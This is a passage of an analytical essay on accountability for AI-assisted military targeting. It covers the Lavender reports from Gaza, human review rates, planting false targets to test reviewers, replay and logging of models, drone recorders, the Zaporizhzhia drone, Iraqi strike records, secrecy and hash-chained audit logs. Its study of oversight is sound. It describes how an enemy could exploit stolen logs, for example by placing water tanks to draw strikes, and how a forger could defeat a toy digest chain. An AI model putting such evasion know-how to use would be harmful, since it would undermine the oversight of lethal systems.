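Kahn and colleagues go slightly too far when they cite the *Post* to call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". The review times in the *Post* do suggest that 20 seconds was not the general practice, but the paper also describes attacks with no confirmation, which is at least as damning. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The safest conclusion is that the directives required real checks, and that several people from inside the army say some units skipped them.

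Kahn and colleagues argue more convincingly that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had accepted. They distinguish an operator who trusts a machine too much from an organisation that orders its staff to trust it. B. says the army told officers to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, and that superiors kept shouting for more targets. An officer who checks only what the procedure requires isn't showing automation bias. As in the Tornado shooting, the people who wrote the procedure have more to explain than those who followed it, but investigators working from an approval log with B.'s name on every line would look towards B.

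### What a human reviewer adds

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, draws on his own mistake to argue for keeping people in the decision. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a long firefight in August 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He gave permission to fire, his men fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

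Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions between his sources, but he objects to letting it decide, at least in close ground combat. He argues that soldiers use behaviour and context to work out whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, while software only compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as high altitude or the open ocean.

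His story is better evidence that people can answer for their decisions than that they make good ones. He had excellent information and still got it wrong, and nobody can say what a machine would have done. But he could tell his commander what he had known and why he had believed it, whereas B. could have told an inquiry little more than that the voice was male.

Other military evidence, however, suggests that a human check can remove correct information as well as errors. B. defended the system partly by saying that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and exhaustion do affect judgement. Kahn and colleagues also mention the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,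 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The claim that human review adds little is too strong as a general rule. Even the reviewer who catches only 30 per cent of errors prevents three mistaken attacks in every 100 nominations, sparing the people in those three houses. The critics are right that her approval makes the seven mistaken attacks she misses look as though someone had checked them. Ramos's argument doesn't apply well to her, because the judgement he describes depends on seeing what people are doing, and she may have only a score and an old photograph.

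### Making reviewers look at the evidence

Supporters of accountability-by-design can reply that the approval screen is badly designed and that engineers can improve it. The simplest change is to show the evidence before the recommendation. In the invented case, the officer would see the satellite image and its date, and record whether she thought the building was a weapons store, before the software showed her its score of 91 per cent. If her judgement differed from the software's, a second officer would review the case.

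Participants in the aircraft experiments followed roughly this order. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software help less reliably, because simplistic or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. Even with the score hidden, the officer knows that the system chose this building out of thousands, and that alone suggests it is a target. Engineers could mix in some buildings that the system did not nominate, though this would give her more work.

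Engineers do not necessarily resist requests for better interfaces. In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, the law professor Crootof gives an example from URSA, an urban reconnaissance programme. She was then a visiting scholar at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme's ethics advisers asked for a more intuitive interface that would bias operators less. The designers welcomed this as good engineering and gave operators more information and options. Crootof says this reduced the risk of certain accidents, but she gives no figures for operators' errors before and after the change.

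An army can also require the officer to write a reason, such as why she believes the building is a weapons store, before the approval button works. A forum can then question her about that reason, although tired officers will soon start pasting in phrases like "consistent with military use". Answers to factual questions are harder to fake. If the software asks for the date of the newest image, the officer has to find it, and she may well stop if the image is nine weeks old.

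The same answer also makes her easier to blame. If she types the date and approves the target anyway, investigators have proof that she knew it. To keep her from taking the blame for the system's failures, the army would also have to record the conditions she worked in: how many nominations were waiting, how long she had been on shift, and who had set the daily quota.

Stated reasons are one form of deliberate friction, which slows people down when they might otherwise accept an output without thinking. DARPA has a research programme on this called *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT). The agency argues that companies have an incentive to make AI models smooth and pleasant to use, which may lead people to use the outputs uncritically. It also says that no existing system can identify when and how to add friction to a dialogue. According to a University of Maryland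 project page, FACT's software should track the assumptions on both sides of a conversation, assess the consequences of possible actions, and show the user hidden costs and assumptions.

For example, an officer might ask an AI assistant to prepare an attack on the building. The assistant could first point out that the plan assumes nobody has moved in since the image was taken, and ask whether she has newer evidence. *A Taxonomy for Positive Friction*, which comes from a project linked to FACT, hypothesizes that pauses and questions at strategic moments will help people and AI systems complete tasks together. This is plausible, but the hypothesis is about conversations, and an army would still have to test whether such questions raise an officer's catch rate for targets. An officer who sees the same warning sixty times an hour will learn to click past it, so the questions should appear only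 when an image is old or the sources conflict.

These safeguards fail if the officer has no time to think. A workload cap limits how many nominations each officer may receive. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the software would release six nominations an hour to each officer. A commander with sixty nominations an hour would then need ten officers or have to let some targets wait. Commanders under pressure will want to lift the cap, so the log should record who lifted it and when.

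The reported figures from Gaza give a rough idea of how much time longer checks would take. Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The *Post* reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's targeting centre early in the war. If all of them had worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they could have spent an hour on each person in 15 to 16 days. But they had other work, and some of the information would have gone out of date before it was reviewed. Even so, an hour per person was not wildly impractical for an army willing to attack more slowly.

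### Planting false targets

These measures may raise the catch rate, but an army won't know unless it tracks that rate. The most direct way is to plant nominations it knows are wrong among the real ones and count how many each reviewer rejects. Airport security already does something similar. Software inserts images of guns or bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then tells the screener it was a test. This shows that an organisation can test its reviewers during live work, but not what the results would be for targeting, because spotting a gun in a suitcase is a different skill from realising that a family has moved into a house.

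The army reportedly checked Lavender by comparing a sample of its choices with the judgement of intelligence staff. The army could use this to estimate how often the system was wrong, but not how many of its errors an officer in B.'s position would stop.

A fair test needs many planted cases. With ten cases and a pass mark of five, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 30 per cent will pass about 15 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate is 60 per cent will fail about 17 per cent of the time. With forty cases and a pass mark of eighteen, those chances fall to about 3 and 2 per cent. If one nomination in twenty is planted, a reviewer has to see 800 nominations to see forty planted ones. At six nominations an hour, that takes nearly seventeen eight-hour shifts. An army could get an answer sooner by pooling a whole team's results, but it would learn less about each person.

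The planted cases also have to resemble the system's actual errors. If every planted target were a woman, reviewers could get a perfect score by checking only the target's sex. Useful cases would include an old image of a building that has changed hands, or a phone that now belongs to a militant's brother. The army should also test reviewers with nominations it knows are good, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error without distinguishing good nominations from bad ones.

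The obvious danger is that someone attacks a planted target. An airport screener who misses a fake gun lets nothing dangerous through, but an officer who approves a fake weapons store starts a process that ends in an airstrike. The software would have to remove each planted target as soon as the officer decided, and a separate system should check for any that remained before approved targets reached a pilot. Giving the fakes coordinates in an empty training area would make a failure less deadly, though an observant officer might recognise the location.

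Testing would also change who has to explain a mistaken attack. Without it, a commander can say that an officer approved every target and that he had no reason to doubt her. If the tests show that his reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors, and he keeps sending them sixty nominations an hour, a forum can ask him to explain that decision.

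## Whether records can explain what a system did

An army can test its reviewers to find out how many of the software's errors they miss, but this won't explain why the software makes those errors. In the invented case, the log shows the inspector that a satellite image of a building went into the model and a score of 91 per cent came out. It doesn't show why the score was 91 rather than 40, because no programmer wrote a rule linking the image to the score. The model learned patterns from training images and stores them as millions of numbers, none of which stands for anything as simple as "weapons store".

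Critics argue that records can't provide the explanation that accountability requires. They add that a record may be destroyed with the weapon, or may describe a model that engineers have since changed. How much these objections matter depends on what a forum is trying to find out, because "explain what the system did" can mean three different tasks.

### Reconstruction, replay and explanation

Reconstruction means establishing what happened and in what order: which image the software used, when the score appeared, who approved the target and when the bomb fell. It requires accurate clocks and complete entries from every system and person involved, but no understanding of the model. It fails when an entry is missing, such as the record of what was on the officer's screen in the invented case.

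Replay means running the same model on the same inputs to check whether it gives the same output. An inspector needs an exact copy of the model, its settings and the original sensor data. If the army kept only a compressed copy of an image, the replay might give an output of 84 instead of 91, and the inspector wouldn't know whether the compression had caused the difference.

Explaining an output means finding out what in the input produced it. Replay helps because the inspector can change the input and run the model again. Suppose she paints out the tyre tracks beside the building and the score falls to 35. The tracks evidently mattered, although the editing itself may have lowered the score by making the picture too unlike the training images. She still doesn't know why the model associates tracks with weapons. Perhaps most of its training pictures of weapons stores were taken in muddy places.

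If the system includes a language model, she could ask it for its reasons. But its answer would be another output, which could be fluent and wrong. She would have to test the answer the same way, by removing whatever it cited as decisive and seeing whether the score changed.

Asking a second model to find the cause of a failure from the log does not work very well. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of logs from teams of AI agents that failed at a task. The best language-model judges named the agent at fault in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. When Du and Chen repeated the test with a different model, the best results were 51 and 34 per cent. These failures happened between agents rather than inside a single model, and none was military, but the results suggest that someone can have the whole transcript of a failure and still not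 know what caused it.

### Why a replay may not match

Some models choose partly at random among possible outputs. To repeat the choice, an inspector needs the random seed, the number from which the computer generated its random sequence. The result can vary even without deliberate randomness, because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Du and Chen had to run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because handling several requests together changed the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but if the army accepts nominations that score at least 90, a change from 89.9999 to 90.0001 means it accepts a target it would have rejected.

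When an exact replay is impossible, the inspector can run the model many times. If it nominates the building in 640 of 1,000 runs, she learns that the nomination was fairly likely, but she still doesn't know exactly what produced it that day.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from new data after deployment, makes replay much harder because the version that chose a target may since have been replaced. Engineers would have to save a copy before every update, or save the starting version and all the data it later learned from, in order. Areej, writing for Homeland Security News Wire, points out that an enemy can also use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort what such a weapon observes, and so influence how it adapts. An inspector would then have to examine the data the weapon learned from in the field as well as the data from the attack. Areej does not claim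 that this has happened yet, and she says the drones in the recent Ukrainian and Russian cases were not adapting to battlefield data.

Ordinary updates already cause a milder form of the problem. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target-recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data to stay accurate as the enemy changes how it evades them. An army that keeps only the latest version can't rerun the one it used in last month's attack. However, if a model changes only when engineers install an update, they can easily save every version. Weekly versions of 500 megabytes each would take up 26 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

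Interacting systems can mislead an inspector even if she can replay each one perfectly. Suppose one program flags a van because it stopped at a suspicious building. A second program then raises the building's score because a flagged van stopped there. An officer sees two systems agree, and each has worked as designed, but both rely on the same original suspicion. To discover this, the inspector needs a record of which output each system relied on.

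### What an expendable drone can preserve

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka have proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" that stores what the robot sensed and relevant data about its internal state, much as an aircraft carries a flight data recorder built to survive a crash. This would suit a drone that returns, but on an attack drone designed to explode, the recorder would need armour to survive the blast. The armour would add weight and cost to a weapon that armies buy because it is cheap.

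Suppose the drone's camera produces 5 megabytes of video a second. A 20-minute flight produces 6 gigabytes, which is easy to store on board. A recorder could also overwrite old video and save only the minute around an engagement, which is 300 megabytes. It would be harder to send the video before the drone explodes. The table shows how long sending each type of record would take over a link of 1 megabit a second. The sizes of the still picture and the log entry are assumed.

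| What the drone sends | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| The whole flight on video | 6 GB | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| One minute of video | 300 MB | 40 minutes |
| One compressed still picture | 200 KB | 1.6 seconds |
| One log entry | 1 KB | 0.008 seconds |

In its final minute, the drone can send 7.5 megabytes, or 2.5 per cent of that minute's video. This is enough for a log entry every second and thirty stills in total, which together take up about 6 megabytes. The entries could give the drone's position, how it classified the object it detected, its confidence in that classification, the software version and the authorisation it was acting under. An inspector could reconstruct the attack quite well from these records. She might be able to replay the model's choice of target if one of the stills was the exact image it used, but not if the choice depended on hundreds of earlier frames.

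Jamming could stop a drone from sending any of the 7.5 megabytes, and some drones have no transmitter at all. The army that launches them can still keep a copy of everything it loaded before launch, including the model, the maps, the list of target types and the name of the person who authorised the mission. These copies stay at the base, so they survive if the drone is destroyed. They show what people told the drone to do, but they don't include what its sensors detected during the mission.

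The Ukrainian test with ten autonomous drones left its operators in this position. Its developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. According to Tom's Hardware, people later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. Such an inspection can show who died, but if the model misidentified someone, it can't show what the model mistook them for.

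### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

A weapon's wreckage can preserve more information than its makers intended. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no person had been flying it. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks.

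Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, adds that about six flew together without transmitting radio signals. That rules out control by radio, but *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone without an antenna might only be following a programmed route. Better evidence came from the drone's Nvidia minicomputer, which the Russians had not encrypted. Investigators said it contained terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of object the developers had trained the drone to attack.

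The conclusion is plausible but not certain. The investigators belong to a country at war with Russia. The Times photographed the computers in two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed. The evidence that Russia has built such drones is therefore stronger than the evidence about what the drone in this attack was aiming at in its last seconds.

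A full explanation of the Russian drone's target-recognition model would probably not explain why three civilians in Ukraine died. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause seems to have been a navigation failure. Someone had also decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and that person's name would be in Russian mission files rather than in the wreckage.

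### The strike in Iraq

In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) said it was impossible to determine whether AI was used in American air strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The original report, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, covers only one strike and a statement from one spokesperson.

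On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision to identify possible threats. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

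When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

The two answers could both be true, since an investigation will find no indication of AI if nobody looks for one. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says that they have not examined the technology used to select the target. The second answer is also narrower than Hehir's version of it. It may mean that the military kept no record of which strikes used AI, or only that the spokesperson couldn't match this strike to Moore's remark. Someone inside Maven, the targeting system, might have been able to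 find out whether this strike used AI.

Either way, the investigation had apparently not settled the question. Public documents were unclear even about where the deaths happened. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an earlier entry in its archive, notes that an official report admitted two civilian deaths without specifying whether they were in Iraq or in Syria on the same day.

Ukrainian investigators working from an enemy's wreckage established more about AI's role than CENTCOM's spokesperson did about a strike by its own side. Neither an opaque model nor a destroyed recorder explains this failure. The army could give every AI nomination a reference number and copy it into the strike file. An investigator could use the number to find the system, its version and the image, and storing it would take a few bytes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, already puts a standard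 label on AI-generated intelligence, according to Airwars. The label helps an investigator only if it stays attached when someone turns the intelligence into a target.

### Audit trails and the Pentagon's software rule

Supporters of accountability-by-design want the record to begin long before an attack. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a running record of a model's data, training runs, test results and deployments, along with each approval or waiver, who gave it, and why. Its example is an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was running, which prompts and settings were active, and who had authorised them. At many organisations, this information is scattered across emails and configuration files.

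A military audit trail could record what people knew about a system when they approved its use. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq. If testers knew this before a deployment there, the trail should contain their results, the name of the person who approved the deployment, and any conditions attached to it. A forum could then question that person without understanding the model's internal calculations. Ojewale and colleagues have built software to collect such records, but an army would also have to link them to particular attacks, protect them from alteration, and control who reads them.

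The Pentagon now requires part of this. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, requires software teams to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" in a package of evidence about the software. Teams must also set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and monitor them in operation.

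The record-keeping rule covers models "used to generate or test software", which most naturally means coding assistants, and it appears in a section on AI in software development. But its stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable, so officials could reasonably apply it to a target-recognition model inside the finished product too. The instruction exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

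Even on the broader reading, this paragraph would not have answered the question about al-Rawi. An investigator could look up which version of Maven existed in February 2024 and what data its developers had used, but not whether Maven had picked out the parked car. In the invented case, the record might show that all the training images came from one muddy region. That would give the inspector a good reason to test the tyre tracks, provided the army had also kept the model and the image.

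### Tracing causes through several systems

Du and Chen propose Audita, a method that addresses the problem of interacting systems. It is designed for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors that send one another commands. Each participant signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. Software seals the messages so that later changes are detectable. In the example of the van and the building, an inspector could follow the citations back to the single suspicion behind both scores.

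After an accident, the software discards any command whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining messages that, if changed, would have prevented the harm, and checks the result by re-running the events with those changes. A message's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the sum of the size of that set and the number of other facts the analysis must hold fixed.

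Suppose an imagery system and an intercept system both recommend a building as a target, and the officer would have attacked on either recommendation alone. Removing only one would not have prevented the attack, so a simple test of whether it would have happened anyway clears them both. Audita gives each a score of one half, because both recommendations would have had to change to prevent the attack. If the officer had needed both recommendations, removing either would have prevented the attack, and each would score 1. The scores are therefore not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. The method can also count an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required order to halt.

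Du and Chen count a participant as culpable only if it was a cause of the outcome and also breached a duty registered in advance. The results therefore depend heavily on how the duties are written. In one test, changing only the standard of duty changed the findings of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases. The invented army's requirement for "recent" imagery would give the software almost nothing to check, while a fourteen-day limit would reveal a clear breach.

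When teams of language models failed to solve school mathematics problems, Audita assigned responsibility with an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge. It was also tested on several types of simulated robot accident and recovered the correct answer in every one. That result is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the correct answers came from re-running the simulation under much the same definition of responsibility. The most useful result may come from 300 simulated cases in which nobody was at fault. Audita blamed nobody, while the language-model judges always named a culprit, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

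An army would struggle to meet the method's conditions because it could re-run the software but not the officer's decisions. When Du and Chen applied a reduced version to logs that they couldn't re-run, it identified the responsible agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, no better than the judges. The method also can't detect influence outside the recorded messages, such as the pressure from superiors that B., the Israeli officer, described. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the record, the method could no longer detect 15.7 per cent of the responsibility.

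Audita can handle about eight possible causes in one second, and its computing time doubles with each additional one. At that rate, twenty would take a little over an hour and thirty about seven weeks. An inquiry could wait that long, but a large operation might have hundreds of possible causes, which would take far too long to analyze. Du and Chen have not yet tested the method on physical robots. The method is also designed to examine an event rather than a model, so it might establish that the score of 91 led to the attack without explaining why the model produced that score.

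### Evidence about human choices

Some supporters reply that accountability doesn't require explaining the 91, because a forum has to judge what people decided and what they knew. In the invented case, the inspector needs to know why nobody limited the age of images and who set the pace of sixty nominations an hour. After the Tornado shooting, British investigators needed to know how broad the computer's criteria were, and they could read the criteria directly.

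A strike on a girls' school supports the same view. According to Air Force Times, Matviyuk, who works on drone autonomy, thinks the Pentagon's use of AI was not the problem. Nobody had updated the target data since the school replaced a military headquarters at the same coordinates, and the people whose job was to verify the data had already been cut. If he is right, a forum would learn more from the staffing decisions and the date of the last check than from inspecting any model's internals.

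This reply is right about most of the cases so far, but it works less well when everyone seems to have behaved sensibly. Suppose the image of the building is two days old, the officer spends ten minutes on it, and the model has passed all its tests, but the building turns out to be a bakery. The records of human choices contain no obvious mistake, so the inspector can't tell whether the testers missed something they should have found.

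She reruns the decision with the water tanks on the bakery's roof edited out of the image, and the score falls from 91 to 20. The model seems to have mistaken the tanks for rocket launchers. This is far from a full explanation of the model, but she can now ask the testers whether any of their pictures included rooftop water tanks, and ask the commander to recheck every other nominated building that has them. If the army had deleted that version of the model in a routine update, she couldn't have run the test, and the other buildings might have stayed on the list.

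## Military secrecy

The inspector found out about the water tanks on the bakery's roof because the army gave her its model and its images. Outsiders rarely get that much access, and critics raise two different objections based on military secrecy. Some, often inside the armed forces, argue that disclosure harms security, because records detailed enough to explain an attack would also help an enemy. Others argue that secrecy makes accountability empty, because the institution under examination controls the evidence. Meeting one objection can make the other worse, since publishing all the logs would inform the army's enemies and showing them to nobody would leave the army to judge itself.

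### What an enemy could learn

Suppose a spy steals a month of logs from the army in the invented case. The image timestamps show how often the army's satellites pass over the town. The scores show which buildings the model missed, and so how to hide a weapons store. The bakery inquiry may be the most useful file, because an enemy who reads it could draw bombs by putting water tanks on empty buildings, or on buildings full of civilians. A reference to an informant's report could get the informant killed.

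A central log helps an inspector compare thousands of attacks, but it makes such a theft worse because a spy can take thousands of records at once. The army could leave full records with the units that made them and keep only reference numbers in a central index, though an inspector looking for a pattern would then have to request files from one unit after another. Logs on vehicles and drones are easier to protect. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and stops someone who captures a logging machine from reading the entries it made before the capture. The method does not protect against a spy who works in the office where analysts read the log every day.

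These are strong reasons not to publish logs, but weaker reasons not to keep them. The army already stores the images and intercepts it uses in combat, and a spy who can reach the log can probably reach some of those too. The log adds a list of the army's mistakes, which the army itself needs if it wants to stop bombing civilian buildings.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that AI makes an old problem of secrecy worse. In a shorter version of the argument, published under the same title in Just Security, she says that national security decisions already happen inside a black box of classified information. AI systems are often black boxes too. When an agency uses one to make classified decisions, outsiders can't see the decisions, and the officials who made them may not fully understand them.

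Deeks thinks secrecy allows sloppiness and groupthink to go uncorrected, though she does not assume that officials act in bad faith. Democracies therefore rely on substitutes for the public, such as legislators and judges, to examine what it can't see. Those substitutes were already weak before AI. In *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, a report of a lecture by Deeks, Handrinos (2026) writes that members of Congress depend on the executive for their information, while courts must wait for someone to bring a case and then largely defer to the executive. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) adds that Congress may not even know which incidents to investigate. A senator is unlikely to find out whether software helped choose a target in Iraq if a military spokesperson can't tell.

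*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, calls the result "double unaccountability". After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders often can't tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. Even if they could, the error might lie with the people who developed, trained or used the model. Some of those people may work for contractors, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

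The inner box is probably less of an obstacle than the metaphor suggests, since a forum can often judge people's choices without understanding the model, if it can see the file. But one of Deeks's examples, which doesn't involve AI, shows that a right to information can be insufficient. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how certain surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which handles classified cases, so the judges did not get the accurate account they were entitled to.

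### Forums behind closed doors

Supporters of accountability-by-design reply that accountability requires a forum with access to information, but that forum need not be the public. Under Bovens's definition, an officer can explain her conduct in a closed session to people with security clearances. Accountability then depends on what those people may see and whom they can compel to answer.

| Forum | What it may see | What it may compel | Main weakness |
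|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared legislators | Classified briefings and documents, but often not about operations under way | In the UK and US, information from agencies; in India, nothing | They may not know what to ask for |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Nearly all the department's records | Documents and testimony | The defence secretary can halt some inquiries |
| A court in closed session | Evidence that bears on the case | Documents and witnesses, unless the government claims a privilege | Someone has to sue or prosecute first |
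| An independent review board | Classified files within its remit | Whatever its founding law allows | A narrow remit and a small staff |

The inspector general is best placed to read a whole log. But under the Inspector General Act, the US defence secretary can stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if this is necessary to protect national security. The inspector must then inform Congress. Legislators have less access to files but can rewrite the rules or cut a budget. The inspector could examine the image, the model and the approval record, then report the findings to a committee, which could question the commander.

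Giving overseers expertise is harder than giving them clearance. Deeks proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and an expert board that might resemble the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Patel agrees that such a board is critical, but thinks the existing one would need a much broader mission and far more resources.

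### Notice within 72 hours

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) makes a detailed proposal for informing legislators. It covers only offensive cyber weapons that can start an operation without a person approving it at the time. When a government authorised such a weapon for a use that might affect civilian infrastructure, it would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with access to classified material. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

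The notice would confirm that the government had established internally which unit deployed the weapon and who commanded it, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would identify the range of targets and the foreseeable collateral effects but omit the underlying classified evidence. The committee could then question the technical staff behind the internal review in closed session and publish a redacted summary.

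That questioning is essential, because a confirmation that somebody assessed proportionality is no better evidence of a real assessment than the signature of an officer who approves every target. Malik and colleagues argue that false written assurances are easy to give, while several people would struggle to keep up the same false story under follow-up questions. This is plausible, but they concede that they know of no direct test of it in classified oversight. They also note an older finding that legislators tend to do too little of this laborious checking.

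The paper compares the laws in six countries, with Canada as an additional example. Most of the committees that can see classified material are not allowed to examine ongoing operations.

| Country | What would stop the committee from receiving the notice |
|---|---|
| United States | Nothing, if the operation is a covert action; military cyber operations fall under different rules |
| United Kingdom | The committee and the prime minister must both agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
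| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | The defence committee has no legal right to classified operational briefings |
| Canada | A minister can block the review of an ongoing activity but must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does |

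Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the United States, could lawfully receive such a notice today. They interpreted the statutes themselves, then had three instances of a language model do the same. All three reached the same conclusion about the United States and rated Germany as a partial case. This is a weak check, since copies of one model probably share its mistakes, but the restrictions in the British and Australian laws are fairly explicit. Malik and colleagues think legislatures originally got access to secrets by promising not to second-guess operations in progress.

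Supporters of accountability-by-design would like other countries to follow Canada, with one addition. The committee would be notified at once, and a minister could postpone the detailed review until the operation ended but would have to explain why. American law already requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of certain sensitive operations within 48 hours, such as those to kill or capture a particular person, but Congress learns of military cyber operations only in quarterly briefings.

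The scheme has gaps. A cyber weapon may do its damage within minutes, so a notice on the third day could come after the harm has already happened. An executive might also avoid the duty to notify by never completing the internal finding that triggers it. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend attaching the duty to the authorisation.

Applying the scheme to targeting software would be even harder. Patel points out that notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, while a system that supports commanders may run continuously. Notifying a committee about each of 13,000 targets would overwhelm it. It would be more useful to report when an army first uses a system in a region, raises the number of nominations each officer must clear, or revises its targeting doctrine, as the Pentagon did without announcement in April 2026.

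### A log that is hard to rewrite

A committee that gets its file a year later needs to know whether anyone has altered it. Engineers can make alterations detectable by using software to calculate a short code, called a digest or hash, from each record. If each new digest also depends on the one before it, changing one record changes every digest that follows. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the use of linked digests for time-stamping to Haber and Stornetta, and the same family of methods now protects website certificates.

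In a toy version, each record becomes a number. Each new digest is the remainder when 7 times the previous digest, plus the new number, is divided by 97. The calculation starts from zero. In the invented case, the image was 63 days old, the score was 91 and the officer took 40 seconds. The first digest is 63, and the second is the remainder when 7 × 63 + 91 = 532 is divided by 97, which is 47. At midnight, the army sends the last digest, 78, to an outside body. Months later, before an inquiry opens, someone changes the image's recorded age from 63 days to 13, which would satisfy a fourteen-day rule.

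| Record | Original number | Original digest | Altered number | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of image in days | 63 | 63 | 13 | 13 |
| Score | 91 | 47 | 91 | 85 |
| Seconds before approval | 40 | 78 | 40 | 53 |

The inspector recalculates the chain from the records she receives and gets 53. The outside body holds 78, so she knows a record has changed, but she can't tell which one from the final digest alone.

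The forger can cheat this toy example by also changing the approval time from 40 seconds to 65, which makes the last digest 78 again. Real digests are much longer, typically 256 bits, and use calculations for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same digest.

The method is useful against the army itself because an outside body holds a copy of the digest. If the army held the only copy, it could alter the image's age, recalculate the chain and present 53 as the original. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological design, acknowledges this weakness in its log. Someone with full control of the log can rewrite the chain or cut off its end, because what remains is still a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose protection assumes that customers trust Amazon and so fails in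 a dispute with Amazon.

Because the digests conceal the records, the outside body doesn't need a security clearance. It could be a court registry, a national archive or an international organisation. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that a treaty organisation collect the digests while the state keeps the full record of each attack, including what the operator saw and a video of her hands on the controls. The organisation could later ask for the record of a suspicious attack and check it against the digest.

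### What the digests can't prove

The method shows only that nobody has changed the records since the deposit. If the officer's software had wrongly recorded the image as 13 days old, the chain would preserve the false number and the inspector's check would succeed. The check would also succeed if the software had never recorded the attack. With one deposit a day, the army also has until midnight to alter the records of an attack it made that morning.

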